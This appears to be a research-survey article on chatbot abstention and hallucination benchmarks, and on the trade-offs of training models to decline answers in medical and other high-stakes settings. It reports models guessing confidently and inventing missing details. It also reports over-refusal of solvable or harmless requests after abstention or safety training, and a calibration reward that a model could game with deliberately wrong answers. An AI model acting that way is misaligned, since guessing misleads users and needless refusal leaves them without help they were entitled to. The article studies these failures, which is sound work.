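Anthropic's researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity on a few invented patients. One was a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under her ribs. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active alongside weaker ones for gallbladder disease. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about a symptom of gallbladder disease instead. This shows that a model can represent a second diagnosis internally without mentioning it, but the researchers didn't test whether such activity predicts a wrong diagnosis.

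Familiarity features seem most promising for detecting missing knowledge, such as when the training text doesn't mention a trail. They could be useless or even misleading when a model misapplies what it knows. For example, asthma is a familiar subject, so these features would not indicate that a particular attack is unusual.

Testing is also difficult because dangerous questions demand very high confidence. Suppose a developer wants to verify that a model's answers are right 99% of the time when their stated confidence is 99%. On 100 such questions, a model that met this standard would still make three or more errors about 8% of the time by chance. A model that is right only 97% of the time would make three errors on average, so the test could hardly distinguish the two. Telling them apart reliably would take many hundreds of questions, and rare emergencies with agreed answers are hard to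 collect in such numbers.

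## How often do chatbots say "I don't know" when they should?

Any internal signal that a model lacks an answer helps the user only if it changes the reply. Measuring how often this happens is hard because someone must first decide when a model should abstain, and the two largest benchmarks made for this purpose use different criteria. On the newer one, the best models of late 2026 vary from almost never guessing when they lack the answer to doing so about two-thirds of the time.

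### Different reasons call for different replies

There are at least four reasons for a chatbot not to give a definite answer, and a plain "I don't know" isn't the best reply in every case. The example questions below are invented.

| Reason | Question | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact | Which gully is the safe way down from this minor peak? | Admit it, and name someone who would know, such as the local rescue service |
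| The user left something out | How many tablets should I give my dog? | Ask what the dog weighs |
| The question rests on a false belief | How deep should I cut a snake bite to let the venom out? | Correct the belief: don't cut it, and get to a hospital |
| Nobody knows | At what time will this slope avalanche tomorrow? | Explain that nobody can predict this, and point to the avalanche forecast |

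*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact version of the dog question. A vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give. The answer is 20 milligrams for a 4-kilogram dog and 200 for a 40-kilogram one, so a chatbot that assumes an average dog could be wrong by a large factor. "I don't know" would be honest but not much help, since the chatbot could work out the dose by asking how much the dog weighs. In the snake bite case, "I don't know" would leave the person still planning to cut.

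Emergencies complicate this because a chatbot can be unsure of the diagnosis but still definite about what to do. Someone with crushing chest pain may leave out their age and medical history, but the chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance without waiting for those details.

### Questions that have no definite answer

AbstentionBench, which a team at Meta released in June 2025, tests most of these reasons. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, along with ordinary questions that it should. The team sorted the unanswerable questions into six kinds. Two involve missing information, either about the situation or about what the user wants. The others are questions with false premises, questions with no agreed answer, questions that depend on personal opinion, and questions about events since the model's training. Apart from recent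 events, the six kinds leave out the plainest case, a settled fact that the model doesn't know.

The team made some of the questions by taking mathematics and science problems from standard tests and deleting everything before the final question. A problem about a woman who has 12 apples and gives away 5 would become just "How many does she have left?" They also kept a copy of each original. A model that does well should solve the original and decline to answer the shortened version.

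The team used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify whether each reply was an abstention, based on the question and the reply. The definition was broad and included admissions of ignorance, caveats, partial answers, and remarks that part of the question was unanswerable. The model's classifications were correct on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. That is accurate enough to separate good results from terrible ones, but not to rank models with similar scores.

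The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention where the model did abstain. A model could get perfect recall by never answering anything, so the team also measured precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high. The models seldom declined a question they should have answered, and almost all their mistakes about when to abstain came from answering questions they should have declined.

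Recall ranged from nearly perfect on Known Unknowns, a set of questions to which nobody has the answer, to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with patient details left out. One likely reason is that questions about the unknowable often look unanswerable, while a medical question with a detail missing still looks like any other medical question. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model led on every dataset. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights did about equally well, though larger models usually do much better on tests of knowledge.

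Models that answered more questions correctly were not always better at abstaining. The more accurate models abstained more reliably on the damaged arithmetic problems, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training. Perhaps a model that has learned more about the world is more likely to give an outdated answer.

### What reasoning training did to abstention

AbstentionBench's most quoted finding is that training a model to reason lowered its abstention by 24% on average. That average comes from two pairs of models. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training in reasoning, and s1.1 is a similar version of Qwen 2.5 32B. The models in each pair share the same pretraining, so the extra training is the obvious explanation for the difference. But two pairs are too few to estimate the average effect for reasoning models in general.

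Both reasoning models were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on. They often made up the missing part of a problem and then solved it. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention either stayed flat or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the team varied its reasoning effort. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer, which resembles what Liu and colleagues found with unsolvable mathematics problems.

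Tülu 3, an open series of models, has a public copy from each stage of post-training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question as the model trained on sample answers and then on human preferences. It got worse in the last stage, when the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check. This is consistent with the idea that grading answers only as right or wrong teaches models to guess, but there was no comparison model that earned credit for abstaining.

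Questions with missing context were an exception to the early improvement, with abstention dropping sharply as soon as the model began training on sample answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the samples contained few questions with a detail missing, so the model trained mostly on prompts that deserved a full answer. This may be the paper's most worrying result for medical advice, since patients often leave out details.

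All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced the commercial ones. The 24% loss may have shrunk or disappeared if developers have added incomplete questions to their reasoning training. The figure is evidence of how one kind of training affected two open models, but it is a poor guide to how Claude or ChatGPT would handle the same questions now.

### Questions the model may not know

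AA-Omniscience covers a case that AbstentionBench mostly leaves out, where every question has a known answer and a model should abstain only if it doesn't know it. Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, the humanities, health, law, software, and science and engineering. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones, partly by trying them on leading models, so that only an expert in the field should know the answers. The questions are therefore a fair sample of specialist knowledge, though wrong answers to most of them couldn't hurt anybody.

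The models get no web search. Their instructions ask for the answer alone, without explanation, and add that if they don't know, it is better to admit this than to get the answer wrong. Another language model then puts each reply into one of four classes. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coke (the fuel) in million British thermal units per short ton:

- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but too rough.
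- "28.0" is incorrect.
- "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted.

Some of the benchmark's grading rules are strict. If the right answer is version "1.5.0" of a program, "1.5" counts as incorrect, so not every answer marked incorrect is made up. A model that says it doesn't know and then names two possible answers is graded as not having attempted the question, even if one of them is right. Because models are told not to explain their answers, the test can't show whether a model would have warned the user that an answer was doubtful.

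Artificial Analysis reports three figures. If a model gets *c* answers right, *i* wrong and *p* partly right, and abstains on *a*, then:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate, applied earlier to SimpleQA, is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out every question the model got right. For example, imagine that two models each answer 100 questions, with no partial answers.

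| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 45 |
| Wrong | 37 | 15 |
| Abstained | 6 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 57% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate | 37/43 = 86% | 15/55 = 27% |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | 37% | 15% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 37/94 = 39% | 15/60 = 25% |
| Net score | 20 | 30 |

Model A gives a wrong answer to 37% of all the questions. Of the questions it doesn't get right, it answers 86% wrongly and abstains on the rest. A user who has just received an answer probably cares most about the share of answers that are wrong, which is 39% for A and 25% for B. This share isn't one of the three published figures.

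Model A is realistic. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. The difference, 37%, is the share of questions it answered wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore 86%, because it gave wrong answers to 37 of every 43 questions it didn't answer correctly.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Model B now correctly answers 20 of the 40 questions it had abstained on, and nothing else changes. It has 65 right answers, 15 wrong answers and 20 abstentions. It makes as many mistakes as before, but its hallucination rate has risen from 27% to 43%, because the rate counts only the questions it didn't answer correctly, and there are now fewer of them. A very low rate can be just as misleading. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on the leaderboard in September 2026, 1%, belonged to a tiny model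 called MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small can't store many facts, so it presumably achieved that rate by declining most of the questions.

The net score avoids both problems, but it penalizes a wrong answer only as much as it rewards a right one. If each wrong answer lost nine points, Model A would score −276 and Model B −90, and both would rank below a program that always abstained and scored zero. Artificial Analysis calculated that even with the milder penalty, such a program would have come fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

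### The newest models

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a new version of 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy for models, then added new ones and corrected faulty ones. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, scores on the new version are not directly comparable with the old ones.

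The leaderboards' written summaries name only the top few models on each measure, but any two of the three figures are enough to calculate the third. The table does this for nine results. The results on the new set come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as it stood at the start of November 2026. Many numbers are calculated from rounded figures, so they could be off by a point or two, and the hallucination rates by slightly more.

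| Model and date of result | Question set | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, November 2025 | Old | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | Old | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Old | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Old | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Old | at most 65% | at most 21% | at most 60% |
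| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | New | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | New | about 66% | about 18% | about 53% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | New | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026 | New | at most 49% | 2–4% | 4% |

Some rows are less certain than others. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44, but its accuracy wasn't among the three highest, so its row gives only upper limits. The limit on Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy assumes that its net score was below the top three. Claude Opus 5.5's row combines an accuracy from one reasoning setting with a net score from another.

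On the old set, Anthropic's gains came mostly from more right answers. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, the net score rose from about 5 to 43, with right answers up 31 points and wrong answers down only 7. When Fable 5.1 didn't answer correctly, it was more likely than Opus 4.1 to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Wrong answers fell further for OpenAI's models, from 49% for GPT-5 to 37% for GPT-5.5 and 21% or less for Astra. Astra also had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.5, which shows that at least part of its improvement came from declining more of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

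Google's Gemini 4 models abstain far more readily. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 9 percentage points fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, but it gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost nine, Carbon would score about 18 per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 about −130. When Carbon answered, it was right about 93% of the time, just above the 90% needed to break even under that scoring. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had guessed on nearly every SimpleQA question it couldn't answer. Within a generation or two, a developer can evidently change how readily its models guess.

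Argon kept its wrong answers to 2–4% of the questions by leaving about half or more without a full answer. That could be worthwhile for someone checking a drug interaction, provided they can ask a pharmacist instead, but it would be tiresome for a student revising for an exam.

These rates probably make the models look better than they are in ordinary use. Few users tell a chatbot that admitting ignorance is better than making a mistake, and GPT-5-mini's runs on SimpleQA showed how much one sentence about scoring can matter. Testing without web search has the opposite effect, because a chatbot that can look up an obscure fact has less need to guess or abstain.

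A model's overall score is also a poor guide to how it does on a single subject. In the original test, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score overall, but Grok 4 had the best score on health. Anyone choosing a chatbot for medical questions would need to see the health results separately.

### Confident answers to health questions

A study published in the medical journal *BMJ Open* in April 2026 tested chatbots on health advice. Many readers will have seen it reported as finding that chatbots get half of medical questions wrong. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, with ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes these subjects as already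 prone to misinformation.

HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that two experts rated 124 of the 250 responses (49.6%) as problematic, with 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots refused to answer only twice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they did better on closed questions than on open-ended ones. When the researchers asked for scientific references, the typical list was only 40% complete.

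Ordinary users should not expect half of a chatbot's medical answers to be wrong. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that the researchers wrote the questions to resemble common searches but also to push the chatbots towards misinformation or advice that goes against medical standards. This kind of stress test is a reasonable way to find weaknesses but a bad way to estimate how common they are. The experts rated completeness as well as accuracy, so a "somewhat problematic" answer did not necessarily contain a false statement. The versions tested were also more than a year old when the study came out.

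Most of the subjects in the study have been researched a great deal, so the two refusals don't mean that the chatbots missed 122 chances to say "I don't know". If somebody asks a leading question about a vaccine myth, the chatbot should explain why the myth is false, and refusing would withhold existing evidence. Either refusal might also have been for policy reasons. The study is decent evidence that chatbots in early 2025 often went along with bad premises and almost never declined outright, but it doesn't establish how often they lacked the knowledge to answer.

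### Abstention where a mistake is dangerous

None of these tests measures exactly what matters for rare, high-risk questions, which is whether a model declines to answer when a wrong answer could injure someone and answers when silence could. AA-Omniscience has a health section, but it penalizes a wrong date in the history of medicine as heavily as a wrong dose. The *BMJ Open* study covers health but recorded hardly any abstentions.

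Penalizing all wrong answers equally can hide how many of them were on dangerous questions. Suppose 10 of Model B's 100 questions were dangerous and carried a penalty of nine for each wrong answer, while the other 90 kept a penalty of one. If all 15 of its mistakes were on harmless questions, it would score 30. If 10 of them were on the dangerous ones, it would score −50. Its published net score would be 30 in both cases.

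HealthBench, which OpenAI built from 5,000 health conversations, is closer to this subject because some of the conversations are about emergency referrals. A model grades each reply against criteria that physicians wrote, and such criteria could reward a chatbot for asking about a missing symptom. But Artificial Analysis lists a single score for the whole set, adjusted for reply length. This average can hide guesses in the few conversations where the chatbot should have asked a question first.

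A better test would also have to penalise excessive caution. A chatbot could avoid dangerous mistakes by sending everyone with a headache to hospital or answering every mountain question with "ask a guide", but such replies are not much use, and people who get them all the time may stop taking them seriously. The test would therefore need pairs of cases, one with the decisive detail and one without, and separate marks for naming the cause and for recommending what to do. When that detail is missing, a good reply might leave the cause open and still tell the patient to go to hospital.

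MediQ comes closest to providing half of such a test, because it shows how a model responds when a medical question lacks necessary information. The older models almost never declined to answer its questions. Kirichenko and colleagues have published their code, so it should be fairly easy to run the same questions on Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. That would show whether a model that has learned not to guess at obscure facts also detects when a patient has left something out, or whether these are separate skills. The older results give some reason to expect separate skills, since the same models that identified unanswerable questions about the universe still answered medical questions when patient information was missing.

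## What reduces confident guessing, and what does it cost?

Google's Gemini 4 models show that a developer can eliminate most wrong answers about obscure facts, but Gemini 4 Argon did so by leaving about half the questions without a full answer. Other ways to reduce guessing also lead to fewer wrong answers but more unanswered questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much wrong answers and missing answers each harm the user, and on how well the model chooses which answers to withhold.

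### A penalty that sets the threshold

In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should penalise errors and state a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. As before, the break-even confidence is the penalty divided by one plus the penalty, which here equals *t*.

A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer at *t* = 0.5, where an error loses 1 point and the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. It should abstain at *t* = 0.9, where an error loses 9 points and the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 point.

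The preprint misprints the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it to 3. With a penalty of 2, a model that was 70% likely to be right would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, even though 70% is below the threshold.

Several Indian entrance exams use penalties like these, as the American SAT once did, and state them in the instructions so that candidates know when to guess. Earlier research on hallucination mostly applied penalties without telling the model about them.

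### Telling the model what a mistake costs

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues call a question an "open rubric" if it states how errors and abstentions will be scored. They also point out that rewarding abstentions works as well as penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.9 and an error 0, a model again gains by answering only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

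They tested open rubrics on SimpleQA with the same four models they had used for the consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions.

| Model | Scoring not mentioned | Scoring stated | Scoring stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
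| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Telling the models how they would be scored improved all four results, by 20 points for Grok 4 but only 3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The consistency check added another 3 to 12 points.

Open rubrics also remove a developer's reason to reject the check, which lowered every model's accuracy when used without them. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, the models used the second answer to pick the better of the two instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by one or two points. This comparison slightly favors open rubrics, because picking the better answer is a different procedure from the one that lowered accuracy.

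The models adjusted somewhat to the stakes, but not enough. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Yet when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

It is also unclear how to use an open rubric outside a test. A parent with a wheezing child won't state a confidence threshold. A developer could put one in the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, but a single number won't suit both film trivia and drug doses. Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely specify a threshold, and that a test with hidden, realistic penalties could show whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be. In their preprint, they call it impractical to base penalties on real harm, which depends on the problem,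 the application and the users.

Prompting a model to think about its uncertainty seems to help less. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 7 billion weights, already trained for accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. With a prompt to analyse its uncertainty, the model's calibration error fell from 37 to 34 points on HotpotQA and from 46 to 39 on other subjects. Accuracy fell by about a point, and on HotpotQA the model wrote more than twice as much text.

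### When silence does harm

All of these scoring rules assume that abstaining costs the user nothing. But a walker who asks for the way off a ridge at dusk and gets "I don't know" may have nobody else to ask. Let *L* be the penalty for an error and *c* the cost of abstaining. Answering is better than abstaining when

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > −*c*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and declining to answer loses nothing, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. The threshold falls to 50% if declining loses 4 points. If declining loses 9 points, as much as a wrong answer, any answer with some chance of being right is worth giving.

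In an emergency, a chatbot can usually do something other than guess or stay silent. Suppose a man with chest pain asks what is wrong, and the chatbot is 60% sure that he has pulled a muscle. If a correct answer scores 1, an error −9 and silence −4, giving the diagnosis scores −3 on average, which is better than silence. The chatbot could instead reply that it can't tell the cause and that he should call an ambulance. If this partial answer scores −0.5, because the ambulance may prove unnecessary, it is much better than either.

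The partial answer also raises the threshold for a diagnosis, because a good fallback gives a chatbot more reason to withhold a doubtful answer. With *c* at 0.5 instead of 4, the chatbot should be 85% sure before it tells him that he has pulled a muscle.

Kalai and colleagues' preprint describes the general behaviour as giving the most useful reply in which the model is at least *t* confident. For example, a model might be 60% sure that a patient has pneumonia and 97% sure that she should see a doctor today. If *t* is 90%, the model should advise her to see a doctor today without committing to a diagnosis.

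*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trains a model with the option to stop at any point in its reasoning and receive a fixed reward, which represents the value of a fallback. The developer can raise the reward to make the model abstain more. A fixed reward is a crude measure for emergencies, though, because "call for help" is excellent advice in a city but may be useless to a climber without a phone signal.

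### Rewarding abstention in training

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They compared it with training that treated abstentions as errors, and with an older method, R-Tuning. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then trained the model to reproduce the resulting answers.

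The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The model received retrieved documents with each question.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Rewards for accuracy only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
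| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with accuracy-only training, TruthRL cut wrong answers by 29 percentage points and correct answers by 8 points. It gave fewer wrong answers and more correct ones than the original model. The result was less favourable for Qwen2.5 7B without documents, where wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% but correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Training a model to abstain can make it refuse questions it could have answered. The original Llama model solved 83% of a set of school maths problems, but after R-Tuning it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The training questions were factual, so the model may have learned to reply "I don't know" to anything that looked unfamiliar. With TruthRL, it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

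Safety training can also make models withhold answers needlessly, though in this case they refuse on policy grounds. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites research in which models refused harmless requests because the wording seemed unsafe. People in danger may well use such wording. For example, a parent whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets might ask how many it takes to kill a child.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. For each reward, the threshold formula predicts when a model should answer, given a penalty of 1 for errors. These results are for Llama on CRAG, one of the four question sets.

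| Reward for abstaining | Threshold from the formula | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. The next step reduced errors by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points. It also made the remaining answers only slightly more reliable, raising the share that were correct from 74% to 76%.

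None of the three versions would be safe where a mistake does serious harm. If each wrong answer lost 9 points and not answering lost none, even the most cautious version would score about −92 per 100 questions.

### Why a bigger penalty can backfire

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that training with a larger penalty can make a model stop answering almost everything, including questions it can solve.

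The collapse starts when a model gets so many training questions wrong that answering loses points on average. Training then lowers its general tendency to answer. If easy and hard questions share that tendency, the model also starts to abstain on the easy ones. As it answers less, it earns fewer of the rewards that could reverse the trend. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the effect of this penalty weakens at the same rate. The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training record looks like steady improvement.

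Che and colleagues found that, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion weights stopped answering questions it could still solve. A model with 7 billion weights eventually began to answer again, but they ran that experiment only once. Their mathematics describes simplified models, and part of it doesn't apply to standard language models, so these small experiments are the main evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

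They also identify a less obvious failure in a common form of reinforcement learning that rescales rewards within each group of attempts at a question. When the model rarely answers, a group usually contains at most one answer, and the rescaling gives that answer the same weight whatever the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should set the threshold at 82%, but it then acts like a penalty of 1, which sets it at 50%. A developer could choose a strict penalty for medical questions and still train the model to a much looser standard.

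### Training the confidence and choosing the threshold later

Che and colleagues train the model to answer every question and state its confidence, and they reward it for being both correct and well calibrated. They withhold low-confidence answers only when people use the model, not during training. In their experiments, this improved accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered.

Damani and colleagues had already trained a model in a similar way, with a method they call RLCR. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

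*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The second term is the Brier score. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40 and stating 50% earns 0.45. The model therefore earns the most when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right.

A model would be perfectly calibrated if it gave a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. With the Brier score, this strategy has no advantage, because a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 at best, while a calibrated answer with probability *p* of being right gets *p*² on average. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, the strategy can increase the reward. A calibrated answer with a 30% chance of being right would get about −0.31 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

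The researchers tested RLCR on HotpotQA questions, after removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them. Its calibration error was 3 points, compared with 37 for accuracy-only training, and its accuracy was only slightly lower (62.1% versus 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, RLCR's calibration error was still large at 21 points, though lower than the 46 points for accuracy-only training. Models trained with RLCR also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

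In one variant, Damani and colleagues showed the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before RLCR training on maths. This version had the best calibration on other subjects, with an error of 18 points, but it also had a more serious side effect, with accuracy there of only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after accuracy-only training. They suspect that the examples made the model lose some of what it had learned before. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

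A developer may not need to train a model to abstain. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only for accuracy and used a separate program to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The system withholds any answer whose estimated chance of being right falls below a chosen threshold.

To compare this with abstention training, the researchers had to make both methods answer the same share of questions. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but the second might be just as reliable if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

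At equal answer rates, the separate estimator gave an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning. The advantage over TruthRL is small, and the estimator won only 17 of 27 comparisons. But the estimator's threshold is adjustable, so a developer could require 50% confidence for film questions and 95% for dosage questions with the same model. With TruthRL, changing the threshold means retraining the model, and even that may not work. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed. Wei and colleagues had found a much larger effect on CRAG, so the result may depend on the models and questions.

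Zhang and colleagues also examined why abstention training works. The original model would have got 84% of the questions wrong on which TruthRL abstained. An estimator that compares the meanings of several sampled answers did equally well when applied to the original model. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that it gave more correct answers, which ordinary accuracy training also achieves.

I am cautious about applying these results to leading chatbots, because the experiments used small open models and mostly trivia or maths, and the leading developers publish little about their abstention training. An estimator that only withholds answers gives the user no help, so a medical chatbot would still need a useful fallback.

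### Looking up the answer

Retrieval, which gives a model documents to read before it answers, is the most natural remedy for missing knowledge. A model that never learned a drug's maximum dose can still copy it from the manufacturer's leaflet.

Wei and colleagues tested the same models with and without retrieved documents. The figures here are averages over the four sets of factual questions, measured before any extra training.

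| Model | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |

Retrieval helped Qwen a great deal. Llama also gave more correct answers, but its wrong answers didn't fall because it abstained less often. Documents can apparently make a model more likely to answer even when its answer is wrong. After TruthRL training, retrieval raised Llama's correct answers from 31.0% to 44.4% and slightly reduced its wrong ones, so the two remedies seem to work well together.

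These tests didn't restrict the model to authoritative sources such as clinical guidelines. Restricting it this way should make it less likely to repeat a false claim, but would also leave more questions without a relevant document. Retrieval can also make a model refuse needlessly. *AgentAbstain* cites evidence that these refusals follow patterns specific to models with retrieved documents, and that the patterns depend on how confident the models are in those documents.

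Better sources also help less when a model misapplies what it reads. In the Tatras case, a climbing guide that calls Świnicka Ławka relatively easy would be accurate and authoritative, but still dangerous for hikers. The model would have to recognise that the guide was for climbers, or ask who was going.

### Asking for the missing detail

A clarifying question can make an unanswerable question easy to answer, such as what dose to give a dog of unknown weight. Suppose a chatbot has a 60% chance of being right now and would have a 95% chance if it knew one more fact. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 9, answering now scores −3 on average, while answering after the clarifying question scores 0.5. Asking is therefore worthwhile unless the harm from the delay outweighs that improvement.

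In an emergency, the delay may do far more harm, but the chatbot can give the urgent advice first. For example, it can tell someone to call an ambulance and then ask whether the patient is breathing. If it asks the question first, a frightened user may lose minutes typing.

Training can improve the questions a model asks when it lacks information. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) point out that earlier methods either taught models a generic refusal or encouraged follow-up questions without checking that those questions asked for the right information. The researchers rewarded a model with 3 billion weights for answering answerable questions correctly, and for abstaining from unanswerable ones and identifying the missing information. They report that it handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1, without getting worse at answerable ones.

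That is encouraging, but a good question helps only if the user can answer it. In the Oxford medical trial, some participants never mentioned important symptoms, and a real patient may not know whether a pain is "radiating" or what a normal breathing rate is. Tests of clarifying questions need to involve real people, or at least scripted replies that are sometimes vague or wrong.

### Are specialised products safer?

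A medical chatbot can combine several of these remedies if it can search medical guidelines, is trained on medical cases and is instructed to ask about warning signs. The RLCR results give some reason to expect a benefit, because the model was much better calibrated on the kind of question it had trained on than on other subjects.

The closest available comparison doesn't show that a specialised health product does better than general models. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases that described only symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and less often than GPT-5.2. However, two conditions are too few to rank the products, and two teams ran the tests separately. A fair comparison would give the same cases to a specialised product and to the general model it runs on, allow both to ask questions, and count needless referrals as well as missed emergencies.

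### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI ranks abstentions above wrong answers in its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. This ranking rules out binary grading, but it allows any size of penalty for wrong answers, so the confidence threshold for answering could be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Under the Model Spec, models should also mention significant uncertainty, particularly when the stakes are high and the user can't easily check the answer.

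Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should express neither more nor less confidence than it has and acknowledge when it doesn't know something. It also says an unhelpful reply shouldn't be treated as automatically safe. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should point them to emergency services or give basic safety information, even when the business that runs the chatbot has restricted it to other subjects. Partial answers like these make it less harmful to withhold a diagnosis.

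Neither document sets a numerical threshold, so it is hard to check whether a particular answer breaks the rules, but open rubrics allow a rough check of how models handle stated stakes. In February 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released before these versions of the documents, still answered too readily when warned in the prompt that a mistake would have serious consequences.
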